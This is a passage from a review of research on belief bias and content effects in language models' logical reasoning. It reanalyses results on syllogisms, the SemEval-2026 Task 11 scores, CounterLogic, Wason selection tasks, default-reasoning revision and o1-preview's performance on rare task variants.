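The two extra errors on valid-implausible items mean little by themselves, because accuracy on those items, averaged over three wordings of the prompt, was 88.9% both with and without a chain of thought. The remaining bias of 0.064 is harder to dismiss, because an unbiased model with the same accuracy would typically score within about 0.02 of zero on a test of this size.

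It is unclear why thinking fails here. Qwen3-32B started with the smallest bias, but the three smaller Qwen3 models all finished well below that level, so it had room to improve. It may have followed the instruction to be concise more strictly than they did. Another possible explanation is that some of the arguments are valid only if the things they mention exist. One of the valid-implausible items reads: all canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats. This requires that canines exist, and someone who thinks about it might object that nothing could be both a cat and a dog. A plausible version about labradors is much less likely to raise that doubt. Both explanations are guesses, and checking them would require reading the model's reasoning. The weakness doesn't seem to be general, since Qwen3-32B gets about 99% on *BIS Reasoning 1.0*, a Japanese set of valid syllogisms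 whose conclusions contradict common belief.

### Fourteen models and a one-word reply

A second study covers more companies' models and contains an apparent exception. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They adapted 40 from psychology research and made three variants of each: one with nonsense words such as "blargs", one with the premises in reverse order, and one with both changes. Every model answered under four prompts and three temperatures (settings for how random its output is). They measured belief bias as accuracy on congruent items minus accuracy on incongruent ones.

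The table gives their results for nine models. The last column is worked out from their figures and explained below.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Gap expected without belief bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5% | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99.0% | +1.9 | +1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 96.0% | +7.5 | +1.5 |
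| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 79.4% | −7.9 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 72.7% | +28.0 | +29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 69.8% | +31.6 | +23.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | −13.7 | −24.6 |

The first four models, from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Zhipu, are reasoning-trained and show almost no gap. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model without reasoning training, has a gap of more than 30 points. Qwen3-Next Thinking is the exception among the reasoning-trained models, with a gap nearly as large as Llama's.

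Most of that gap comes from how the test classifies nonsense items. Half of the 160 syllogisms use nonsense words, and Poddar and colleagues class all the conclusions of these items as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 congruent items are invalid and 58 of the 78 incongruent items are valid, whereas the four combinations of validity and believability would be nearly equal in size if the nonsense items were left out. A model that always answered "incorrect" would get 78% of congruent items right and 26% of incongruent ones, for a "belief bias" of 52 points.

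Qwen3-Next Thinking leaned heavily toward rejecting arguments. When it called an argument valid, it was right 99.2% of the time (its precision), but it accepted only 42.8% of the valid arguments (its recall). Rejecting valid arguments at this rate regardless of their content would produce a gap of about 30 points. The actual gap was 28, so the result is no evidence that belief influenced the model.

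The same calculation changes how other models' gaps should be interpreted. A general lean towards "incorrect" explains about 23 of Llama's 31.6 points, leaving eight or nine that could be belief bias. Gemma 3 27B seems to have an ordinary belief bias, even though its gap of −13.7 looks like a bias against believable conclusions. It accepted 93.1% of valid arguments and more than half of the invalid ones, and that lean towards accepting arguments would alone give a gap of −24.6. CE avoids this problem because it gives the four cells equal weight, so a model that leans towards one answer regardless of content scores zero.

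### Why one reasoning model rejected most valid arguments

It would still be odd for a reasoning-trained model to reject more than half of all valid syllogisms when others reject about one in a hundred. The way Poddar and colleagues turned replies into verdicts may partly explain this. At temperatures above zero, they took up to ten replies per question, stopping after five if all five agreed, and used the majority answer, with ties counted as "invalid".

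Genuine ties can't be the main cause, because they can't occur at temperature zero, where the model answered only once. If ties had caused the whole problem, the model would have accepted nearly every valid argument at temperature zero and only about 14% at the other two settings. That drop would have lowered the average for all 14 models by roughly three points, but the reported results show virtually no difference between temperatures.

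Unreadable replies are a more plausible explanation. A thinking model may write thousands of words before its answer, and if it reaches an output limit first, it gives no answer. Under the procedure Poddar and colleagues describe, five such replies would produce a 0–0 tie, which counts as "invalid". They also sent their requests to whichever provider was cheapest, and providers can set different output limits. A model that reasoned well but often reached the limit would produce results much like this one's. Its "correct" answers would almost always be right, and it would appear to reject everything else.

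This is only an inference, because the paper gives neither an output limit nor a rule for unreadable replies. If the problem had occurred at random, the model would have given the same verdict on all four versions of a syllogism about 59% of the time. It did so 77% of the time, so the problem must have been concentrated in certain syllogisms or prompts. This could be because hard syllogisms lead to long reasoning, but it could also be because the model has a real tendency to reject certain valid forms.

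The study also found, surprisingly, that asking for step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference. Compared with the plain prompt, it changed 374 of 6,720 answers from wrong to right and 389 from right to wrong. But every prompt, including that one, ended with an instruction to answer in exactly one word. An ordinary model that follows this instruction has nowhere to write its reasoning, so the request has no effect. A reasoning-trained model reasons before its visible reply under any of the prompts. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a chain of thought reduces belief bias.

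### Chains of thought that inherit the bias

When a chain of thought is short, belief can affect the reasoning as well as the final answer. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) asked models to reason step by step in a few sentences and cut off their output at 512 tokens. The prompt also told the models to ignore whether the statements were plausible.

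Maraia and colleagues give the example that all cows are mammals and some mammals are not birds, so no birds are cows. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the premises don't rule out a bird that is a cow. The model classified the argument as valid on the grounds that a bird can't be a cow "because a bird is not a mammal", which is true but isn't in the premises. Maraia and colleagues say this kind of failure appears consistently on incongruent items, though they don't count how often. Some students in the 1983 experiments similarly used general knowledge to defend a verdict.

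Even these short chains helped. Maraia and colleagues score a model by multiplying its accuracy by one minus the gap between congruent and incongruent items, so a perfect, unbiased model gets 100. In English, all six models scored higher with a chain of thought than without one, and the average rose from 58 to 72, though Mistral-7B barely improved, from 30 to 34. In Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, they tested three of the models and found small gains or none.

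Three of their models also appear in the study by Bertolazzi and colleagues, whose results can be converted to the same score:

| Model | Maraia and colleagues, direct answer | Maraia and colleagues, chain of up to 512 tokens | Bertolazzi and colleagues, direct answer | Bertolazzi and colleagues, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8 | 81.7 | 44.0 | 76.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79.4 | 86.8 | 75.5 | 94.1 |
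| Qwen3-14B | 72.3 | 83.1 | 68.1 | 96.8 |

Qwen3-14B, the only reasoning-trained model of the three, starts from a similar score in both studies but gains far less under the cap. Qwen2.5-7B, which tends to write short explanations anyway, does no worse under the cap. This pattern would be expected if the cap cuts off long reasoning before it can improve the answer. But the studies also differ in their syllogisms, prompts and methods of extracting answers, and Gemma also does somewhat worse under the cap. The comparison therefore only modestly supports the prediction that belief bias survives when thinking is cut short. Running the same model on the same items with several different limits would give stronger evidence.

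### SemEval-2026 Task 11

The largest collection of recent results comes from a 2026 contest in SemEval, a yearly series in which research teams build systems for the same language task. The contest, Task 11, called for systems that judge syllogisms without being swayed by their content. Its four parts were English syllogisms, English syllogisms with irrelevant premises mixed in, and the same two tasks in twelve languages. The wording was more varied than in most laboratory tests. For example, one premise in the training data is "It is certain that no fish belong to the class of mammals."

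On the first part, a system's score depended on its accuracy and on a measure of content effect, both on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

This content effect differs from CE in two ways. It uses the size of each difference but not its direction, so effects that would cancel out in CE add up. Also, only half of it compares plausible with implausible arguments. The other half compares valid with invalid ones, so a system that favours one verdict gets a higher content effect even if it ignores content.

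The best systems avoided the problem by not letting the language model judge validity. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument in a standard form with letters for the terms, such as "All B are A". An ordinary program then looked up whether that form was valid. This system scored a perfect 100 on the English syllogisms, as did a similar one by Fu, He and colleagues (2026). These scores show that a language model can reliably extract an argument's form, but not that it would judge the argument without bias.

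Gemini 3 Flash did almost as well by itself. Muhamad and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.4% and a content effect of 2.1. They describe two errors in which the model accepted a plausible conclusion that didn't follow, and two in which it had trouble with phrases such as "a number of". Repeated runs produced different errors. Although the model differed from the perfect systems on only a few answers, its score was 45.7, less than half of theirs.

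Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, object to the score for this reason. The English test had only 191 items, about 48 in each cell, and a model with no bias at all will rarely make exactly the same number of errors in each. They show that the expected content effect of an unbiased model with accuracy *a* and *N* items per cell is roughly

200 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) / (π*N*))

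Accuracy in each cell varies by chance, so the difference between two cells is rarely zero, and these differences can't cancel out because the measure takes their absolute values. At 98% accuracy, the formula gives a content effect of about 2.3 from chance alone, which is enough to halve the score. Gemini 3 Flash's content effect of 2.1 is therefore about what an unbiased model with the same accuracy would get.

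The formula for the score then magnifies small differences near zero. A system that got 190 of the 191 items right would score about 58. Kartáč and colleagues calculate that even with 1,000 items, a single error would lower the score by more than 15 points. When they compared the English submissions with simulated unbiased systems, only four showed a content effect larger than chance would explain. The ranking among the leading systems is therefore very weak evidence of which of them is less biased.

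### Reasoning models that did badly in the competition

Some reasoning-trained models seemed to do much worse than Gemini. Kartáč and colleagues asked Qwen3 4B Thinking to judge 500 of the English syllogisms directly. Its accuracy was 84.2% and its content effect was 14.7, too large to be due to chance. When the same model only translated each sentence into logical notation and a theorem prover judged the syllogism, accuracy rose to 95.8% and the content effect fell to 2.3. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on 200 items. Depending on the prompt, accuracy ranged from 65.5% to 80% and the content effect from 14 to 31. These results are hard to reconcile with the 99.5% that GPT-OSS-20B reached in the test by Poddar and colleagues.

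Wrong labels explain only a little of the gap between 84% accuracy and a perfect score. Kartáč and colleagues found that the official answer was wrong in ten of the 21 errors their full system made on the 500 items, and that most of the other errors came from ambiguous wording. Those ten items are only 2% of the total.

A tendency to favour one verdict explains more. For example, one version of Akinfaderin and Diallo's system relied on a logic solver alone for its verdicts. A language model extracted the form of each argument, and when it made a mistake, the solver usually returned "invalid". This version got 98% of invalid arguments right but only 52% of valid ones. Its accuracy hardly differed between believable and unbelievable conclusions, but the competition's measure gave it a content effect of 26.

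The accuracy figures suggest that something similar happened to the reasoning models. The content effect would be twice the error rate if every error came from belief bias, and equal to the error rate if every error came from calling valid arguments invalid regardless of content.

| Model and prompt | Content effect if all errors come from belief | If all errors come from a lean | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
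| Qwen3 4B Thinking, asked directly | 31.7 | 15.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, step by step | 69.0 | 34.5 | 31.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, one-word answer | 42.0 | 21.0 | 13.7 |

The reported figures are close to or below what a lean alone would produce. This doesn't rule out belief bias, since some belief bias mixed with random errors could give the same totals. But when a third of the answers are wrong, a content effect of 31 is not evidence of strong belief bias.

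Unreadable replies could have caused such a lean in the GPT-OSS results, because Akinfaderin and Diallo counted any reply they couldn't parse as "invalid". Bertolazzi and colleagues seem to have left such replies out, because no whole number of correct answers out of all the items in those cells would give their accuracies for Qwen3-4B on invalid arguments. Leaving replies out may overstate a model's accuracy, since a model is more likely to run on too long when a problem is hard. Either choice can affect the results more than the bias under study, especially for thinking models, which write so much.

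Akinfaderin and Diallo also found that prompting for step-by-step reasoning didn't always reduce the content effect. Adding reasoning to the worked examples in the prompt raised the effect from 3.8 to 10.1 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which isn't reasoning-trained, though accuracy hardly changed. The same change lowered the effect from 11.4 to 5.2 for Qwen3-32B. With only 200 items, an unbiased model of this accuracy would average about 5, so the two lower figures are no different from chance.

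In the full system, five combinations of model and prompt voted on each syllogism, and the logic solver decided the 76 of 960 cases where the vote split three to two. The solver overruled the majority in 30 cases and was right in 19 of those 30. Accuracy on invalid arguments with believable conclusions rose from 90.2% to 94.5%, but accuracy on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions fell from 96.0% to 93.8%, so part of the gain came from rejecting more arguments, both valid and invalid.

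### What a near-perfect score can show

The best results come from models that make hardly any errors, and at 98% accuracy CE can't exceed 0.04 anyway.

The two larger Gemini 2.5 models made too few errors to reveal much about belief bias. In the test by Poddar and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected valid arguments about 8 times in 912 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 13 times. Neither accepted an invalid one. Every error was on an argument with an unbelievable or nonsensical conclusion, which is the pattern belief bias would produce. But 58 of the 76 valid arguments had such conclusions, so most of the errors would have fallen on them even without the bias. Many of the errors were probably also repeated failures on the same few syllogisms.

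A model may also have a low CE only because its logic has improved, while its bias towards believable conclusions is as strong as ever, as in the signal-detection example for people. This makes no difference to someone who only needs correct verdicts on syllogisms, but it would matter on problems hard enough to leave the model unsure.

A further concern is that models may have been trained on some of these syllogisms, along with discussions of belief bias. Poddar and colleagues adapted them from published psychology research, and some, such as the argument that roses need water and so are flowers, are standard examples in that literature. But Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on the meaningful and nonsense versions 99% of the time, so memory of particular items can't explain much of its success.

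When the competition made the problems harder by adding irrelevant premises and using twelve languages, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell to 87.0% and its content effect rose to 7.3. An unbiased model with that accuracy would have an average content effect of about 5.5 on a test of this size, so any belief bias is still too small to distinguish from chance. Models stronger than Gemini 3 Flash will presumably make fewer errors on plain syllogisms. At 98% accuracy, it would take roughly 800 syllogisms to distinguish a CE of 0.02 from zero, about twice as many as Bertolazzi and colleagues used and four times as many as the competition used.

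## Does the improvement hold for other kinds of inference?

The improvement holds for some other kinds of inference. On valid arguments that use other rules of inference, two reasoning-trained models do nearly as well with false conclusions as with true ones. On the Wason selection task, reasoning-trained models still score 25 to 45 points higher with rules about obligations than with arbitrary rules, though ambiguous wording probably explains part of the gap. GPT-5.1 did very poorly at withdrawing conclusions that new information undermines, but its reasoning was probably switched off.

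### Nine rules of inference

Syllogisms relate categories, but many other arguments relate whole statements. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) introduces CounterLogic, a test built from nine rules for such arguments, including modus ponens (if p then q; p; so q) and disjunctive syllogism (p or q; not p; so q). The statements concern nested categories, so a disjunctive item with a false conclusion might read: "Either all cats are felines or all felines are cats. Some cats are not felines. So all felines are cats." The test has 1,800 items, 200 for each rule. Half are valid, and half have true conclusions.

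Joishy and colleagues ran 11 models on CounterLogic and five existing tests. They prompted the models to reason step by step and to ignore whether the premises were true. On valid items, the models averaged 72% when the conclusion agreed with their knowledge and 58% when it conflicted, a gap of 14 points. Among the tests, the average gap was largest on syllogisms, at 27 points. The gap on valid items is the first of the two differences that CE averages. A general lean towards answering "valid" or "invalid" can't produce this gap, but the gap excludes invalid arguments, where belief most influenced the students Evans and colleagues tested.

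Two of the models, OpenAI's o3-mini and a 70-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning-trained. DeepSeek made the distillation by training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on text that R1 generated. The table gives the gap on each test, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Test | Nine other models, average gap | o3-mini | R1 distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 33.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
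| CounterLogic | 4.6 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| FOLIO (multi-step deduction) | 15.5 | 14.8 | 15.3 |
| LogicBench (mixed logic problems) | 19.2 | 15.3 | 8.7 |
| KNOT, explicit conflicts | 6.3 | 4.3 | −14.4 |
| KNOT, implicit conflicts | 11.6 | 18.3 | 22.8 |
| Average | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.2 |

o3-mini got 89.7% of valid syllogisms right whether the conclusion was true or false. This is stronger evidence against content bias than matching near-perfect scores would be, because the two scores could have differed by about 20 points at the same overall accuracy. The R1 distillation of Llama 3.3 70B scored 98.6% with true conclusions and 97.6% with false ones, while the original Llama model scored 95.8% and 65.9%. CounterLogic is a weaker test of the improvement because the other models also had only a small gap there.

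The last four tests are harder to interpret. Joishy and colleagues had no labels for which conclusions were true, so they asked each model and used its answers instead. Which problems count as agreeing or conflicting therefore differs from model to model, and one group may be harder than the other. KNOT, which asks questions about passages containing false information, had only about one agreeing case for every 15 conflicting ones. The nearly identical gaps on FOLIO could mean that the conflicting problems were harder for every model, or that reasoning training didn't help there.

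### Longer arguments and negation

The gap stayed at roughly six points when Joishy and colleagues lengthened the CounterLogic arguments. They replaced "if p then q" with a chain such as "if p then x, and if x then q", up to nine steps in all. The added statements were always true, though, so the longer arguments did not contain many more false statements. A long argument full of false statements might give a different result.

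Negation made a bigger difference. The models averaged 84% accuracy on rules without negation and 74% on rules with it. Accuracy was about 32 points higher for true conclusions than for false ones on disjunctive syllogism, and more than 30 points higher on destructive dilemma, which also uses negation. But the average gap over all nine rules was only about four points, so the models must have done better with false conclusions on some other rules. Joishy and colleagues describe the failure as universal across the nine rules, which doesn't fit these figures.

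In one example, belief affected the chain of thought of an 8-billion-parameter distillation of R1. The premises were that if all cars are vehicles then all aircraft are planes, and that some aircraft are not planes. It follows that some cars are not vehicles, but when Joishy and colleagues asked whether there were any such cars, the model repeatedly answered no. When they swapped "cars" and "vehicles", which made the valid conclusion true, it answered yes. In its reasoning about the first version, the model wrote that some aircraft not being planes "directly contradicts the hypothetical scenario", but then concluded that this didn't address the question. One example can't show how often this happens, but it shows that reasoning training doesn't always prevent it.

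### Asking about belief first

Joishy and colleagues also tested a way to reduce the effect, called Flag & Reason (FaR). They first ask the model to answer yes or no to whether the conclusion is factually correct. In the next message, they give it the premises and ask whether the conclusion follows. This halved the average gap, from 14 points to 7, and raised average accuracy by about 4 points. Accuracy rose much more on some syllogisms. On valid syllogisms with false conclusions, Llama 3.3 70B went from 65.9% to 97.5% and GPT-4o from 76.1% to 99.8%. Putting both questions in a single message gave no benefit.

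The two reasoning-trained models barely improved. Averaged over the six tests, o3-mini's accuracy rose by one point, the R1 distillation's fell slightly, and neither model's average gap shrank. Both models already had no gap on syllogisms. Their gaps on FOLIO and LogicBench barely changed, which is further reason to suspect that something besides belief causes them.

It is a little surprising that FaR works, because Evans and colleagues' students were more biased when they considered the conclusion before the premises. Perhaps asking about truth separately makes it clearer that the next question is about something else. Joishy and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but the accuracy figures can't confirm it.

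### Obligation and permission

Some inferences concern what people must or may do. For example, if you must answer a question, then you are permitted to answer it. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested such inferences with three kinds of content: sentences that agree with common sense, sentences that contradict it ("It is not obligatory to care for your children") and sentences with nonsense words. None of their five models is reasoning-trained, so their results show only that the content effect exists in this kind of inference. These are the accuracies on single-premise inferences without a chain of thought:

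| Model | Common-sense content | Nonsense | Contrary content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 87.3% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0% | 81.4% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.5% | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.0% | 60.0% | 72.7% |
| Phi-4 | 88.0% | 84.1% | 75.9% |

Ozeki and colleagues probably swapped Phi-4's first and last figures by mistake in their paper, because only the order shown here fits the number of problems of each kind and the model's overall accuracy. They describe Phi-4 as an exception, but if the order shown here is right, all five models did best with common-sense content. These gaps aren't CE scores, because Ozeki and colleagues sorted the problems by whether the sentences were sensible, without matching that against validity. The pattern was less regular on syllogisms about obligations, where GPT-4o scored 83.1% with common-sense content, 78.8% with contrary content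 and 73.1% with nonsense.

Chain-of-thought prompting changed accuracy on the single-premise inferences by less than four points, though it raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the syllogisms from 78.3% to 85.9%. Some errors came from wording. Given the premise that you must look after your health, GPT-4o did not infer that you "can choose" to do so, because "can choose" suggests that the action is optional. The answer key treats the phrase as a statement of permission, but taking it to mean that the action is optional is at least as natural.

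### The selection task

*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, tests nine models on the Wason selection task. The researchers wrote 80 problems with rules about obligations or prohibitions, such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", and 80 with arbitrary rules about cards. Four of the models are reasoning-trained and could think before answering. When an answer didn't fit, the researchers raised the output limit, up to 11,000 tokens. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the right cards.

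| Model | Obligations and prohibitions | Arbitrary rules | Gap (points) | Gap on "if p, then not q" rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.5% | 40.0% | 27.5 | 35–45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100.0% | 70.0% | 30.0 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5% | 52.5% | 45.0 | 15–30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8% | 60.0% | 38.8 | 15–25 |

Most of these models are nearly perfect on obligations and prohibitions but much less accurate on arbitrary rules. With worked examples added to the prompt, gaps of 25 to 41 points remained. Reasoning training seems to have raised accuracy without closing the gap. Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to reason step by step, had a similar gap of 38.8 points, scoring 83.8% on obligations and prohibitions and 45.0% on arbitrary rules.

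Part of the gap probably comes from information missing from the prompt. In one problem, the rule is "If a symbol is a spiral, then the opposite side is a primary color", and the cards show a spiral, a triangle, red and green. The expected answer is to turn over the spiral and green. But the prompt doesn't specify that each card has a symbol on one side and a color on the other. If the triangle card had a spiral on its back, it would break the rule, so a careful solver might turn over the triangle too.

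The answer key is harder to defend when a rule has two negations. One such rule is that if there is no musical note on a card, there is no word for a feeling on its other side. Taken literally, this rule applies to a card showing "Fast", which isn't a musical note, so the solver has to check its back, but the answer key leaves that card out.

The reasoning-trained models' errors fit this explanation. On arbitrary rules without a negation, they chose the card corresponding to the triangle 25% of the time, compared with 2% on the other arbitrary rules. On arbitrary rules with two negations, they chose the card corresponding to "Fast" 53% of the time, compared with about 6% when the first half of the rule had no negation.

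For rules of the form "if p, then not q", the literal reading and the answer key agree. The last column of the table gives the gap on those rules alone, with a range where the published choices don't determine the exact accuracy. The gap falls to five points for GPT-OSS-120B and roughly halves for the two Qwen3 models, but not for GPT-OSS-20B. This comparison has only 20 problems of each type, so five points is a single problem. Still, some advantage for obligations and prohibitions seems to remain in three of the four models.

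It is debatable whether this advantage is a failure of logic. Checking whether people obey a rule is a more familiar task than checking whether a statement about cards is true, even if the correct choices have the same form. Either way, the advantage is a content effect but not belief bias.

### Conclusions that new information should undermine

The inferences so far are deductive, so adding a premise can't make a valid one invalid. Everyday conclusions are often defeasible, meaning new information can undermine them. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of inferring that Mary isn't an adult because adults have driving licenses and she doesn't have one. That may be a reasonable guess, but learning that Mary is 40 would undermine it.

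Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, generated 900 conversations to test whether models revise such conclusions. Each starts with general rules and facts about things with made-up names. In a simple case, the rules might be that tools are generally made of titanium and that titanium things are generally heavy, and the fact might be that the zibber is a tool. The model then answers whether this information supports the hypothesis that the zibber is heavy. Further facts arrive one at a time, and after each one the model answers the question again with "yes", "no" or "unknown". A new fact can strengthen the hypothesis, for example that the zibber is made of titanium, or weaken it, for example that the zibber is an exception to the rule about tools.

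This is called default reasoning. Sadhu and colleagues also tested inheritance, in which a category passes a property down to its subcategories unless something blocks it. A program based on a formal theory of this kind of reasoning produced the correct answers.

Their main measure looks at updates that arrive when the model's previous answer was "yes":

BiasGap = accuracy when the update supports the hypothesis − accuracy when the update undermines it

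A positive BiasGap can indicate confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for a conclusion one already holds and to resist evidence against it. Belief bias depends on prior knowledge, such as knowing that cigarettes are addictive. In DERELAB, the model has no prior knowledge of zibbers and forms its conclusion about the zibber during the conversation. A model could have one bias without the other, so a BiasGap can't be compared with a CE score.

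BiasGap has another weakness. The right answer is normally "yes" after a supporting update and "no" after an undermining one, so a model that always answers "yes" gets a BiasGap of 1, even if it doesn't use the evidence.

### What GPT-5.1's score means

GPT-5.1 had the highest BiasGap on default reasoning, 0.935, while Qwen3-32B in thinking mode had a BiasGap of only 0.008. GPT-5.1 can reason at length, but it's unclear whether it did so here, because Sadhu and colleagues don't state the reasoning effort they used for either of their GPT models. They call GPT-5.1 "standard" and GPT-5-mini "compact reasoning".

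The default settings may explain this result. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025), reasoning effort in GPT-5.1 defaults to "none", which makes it behave like a model without reasoning. Earlier models, including GPT-5-mini, default to "medium" and don't support "none", according to Microsoft's programming documentation page *ReasoningEffort type*.

Sadhu and colleagues also report setting the temperature to 0.1 for both models. Users in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, found that reasoning models generally reject such settings, but that GPT-5.2 accepts them with reasoning off. A temperature of 0.1 would therefore be consistent with running GPT-5.1 without reasoning. But according to a user in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, GPT-5-mini accepts only a temperature of 1. The reported settings may therefore not be entirely accurate. Most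 likely, GPT-5.1 ran without reasoning and GPT-5-mini ran at medium reasoning effort.

| Model | Reasoning | Accuracy, supporting update | Accuracy, undermining update | BiasGap, default reasoning | BiasGap, inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Probably off | 97.0% | 3.5% | 0.935 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 97.6% | 30.7% | 0.670 | 0.295 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.008 | 0.065 |
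| GPT-5-mini | Probably medium | 87.1% | 20.3% | 0.668 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Not enabled | 99.4% | 90.7% | 0.088 | 0.249 |

The two Qwen3-32B rows are the fairest comparison, because they come from the same model. Thinking raised its accuracy on undermining updates by nearly 57 points but lowered its accuracy on supporting ones by more than nine. Without that drop, the gap would still have shrunk to about 0.10. Gemma 4 31B also had a small gap on default reasoning, so thinking isn't the only way to get one.

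GPT-5-mini doesn't seem to fit, because it probably reasoned before answering and still had a BiasGap of 0.668. But it seems to have revised its conclusions when updates undermined them. It correctly labelled 95.4% of the undermining updates as weakening the hypothesis, and when the correct answer changed over the conversation, it wrongly kept its original answer only 2% of the time. If it moved away from "yes" but rarely reached the expected "no", it was probably answering "unknown".

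That would be a sensible answer. If the zibber is an exception to the rule that tools are made of titanium, it could still be heavy for some other reason. The default reasoning prompt doesn't specify when to answer "no" and when to answer "unknown". The inheritance prompt includes an instruction to answer "no" if something explicitly blocks the property. With that instruction, GPT-5-mini got 99.7% of undermining updates right. Inheritance problems are also simpler in other ways, so the instruction may not account for the whole improvement.

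The same ambiguity may have lowered GPT-5.1's score, but the model kept its original answer in 43% of the cases where the correct one changed. The order of the questions also affects the BiasGap. Normally the model outputs whether the hypothesis still holds, then what effect the update had. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed this order, the BiasGap rose from 0.670 to 0.816 for Qwen3-32B without thinking, and from −0.007 to 0.259 for a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. They didn't repeat this check with thinking on, so the figure of 0.008 might also depend on the order.

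### Difficulty, wording or missing deliberation?

Among reasoning-trained models, the effect of belief is near zero on valid syllogisms and small on CounterLogic's other valid arguments. With thinking enabled, Qwen3-32B shows almost no confirmation bias on default reasoning problems. Content still has a large effect on the selection task. The gaps on FOLIO, LogicBench and KNOT could have other causes.

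Difficulty doesn't explain this pattern well. o3-mini made more mistakes on CounterLogic than the larger models did on selection-task problems about obligations and prohibitions, yet the truth of the conclusion had little effect on its performance. Adding steps to the arguments didn't widen the gap either. Hard problems leave more room for bias to appear, but difficulty alone doesn't seem to cause it.

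Lack of deliberation best explains GPT-5.1's result, and the change in Qwen3-32B's results when it thinks supports this explanation. It can't explain the selection-task results, because those models were able to think before answering. Wording probably accounts for much of GPT-5-mini's BiasGap and part of the selection-task gap. Thinking may even make ambiguous wording matter more, since a model that reads a rule literally is more likely to find an interpretation the question's author overlooked.

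Three models still have an advantage with obligations and prohibitions on the less ambiguous selection problems, and this is harder to explain away. Testing them on a version of the task that states what is on both sides of every card would show how much of the advantage is real.

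## Can reasoning-trained models follow a rule that contradicts the usual one?

On short problems, the best reasoning-trained models follow an unusual rule they are given almost as well as the usual one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, loses at most three points when a programming language swaps the meanings of plus and minus. But its accuracy drops sharply on long programs, and several other reasoning-trained models fail on short ones too. Some of these drops occur because the variants are harder, but that can't explain the largest drops.

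### o1-preview on rare versions of common tasks

The first careful test came in October 2024, a month after OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1-preview pairs of tasks, one common in online text and one rare. For example, the common task might be to form an acronym from the first letter of each word, and the rare one to use the second letter. They had argued in 2023 that models trained to predict text should do better on common tasks and on problems whose answers are probable pieces of text, and earlier models had behaved that way.

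o1-preview scored about equally well on both members of all five pairs. On acronyms it got 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, a drop of 0.1 points. The five older models in the comparison all did much worse on the rare version of at least some tasks.

The probability of the answer still mattered, as decoding a simple cipher shows. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "efmk". To decode, you count back the same number of places. The method is the same for both shifts, but 13 is much more common online, where people use it to hide spoilers. Someone who decodes "efmk" with the usual shift of 13 gets "rszx".

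A solver who is unsure of a letter can also guess it from the rest of the message, which helps with ordinary sentences but causes errors with strange ones. o1-preview correctly decoded 92% of the most probable messages but only 47% of the least probable. It also did better on probable answers in three other tasks, such as reversing a list of words. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model may drift towards probable text as it writes its chain of thought, or that it may favour lines of reasoning that end in a plausible answer.

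### Why equal scores can hide a difference

When a model scores near 100% under both the common rule and the rare one, the test may be too easy to show a difference. Suppose a model makes one error in 10,000 steps under the common rule and one in 1,000 under the rare one. On ten-step problems it will score 99.9% and 99.0%, a difference that only a very large test could detect. On 300-step problems it will score 97% and 74%.

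McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. When o1-preview had to sort words that all began with *i*, and so had to compare later letters, it did substantially better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. On the cipher, it did about equally well with both shifts when the message was highly probable, but better with the common shift when the message was less probable.

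The length of the chain of thought can show that one version of a task is harder, even when accuracy is about the same. OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning but reported how many tokens it used. On both acronyms and ciphers, the model used far more tokens for the rare version, at almost the same accuracy. When a task is harder for a model, it can still reach the same score by working more slowly or checking its answer more often, which uses more tokens.

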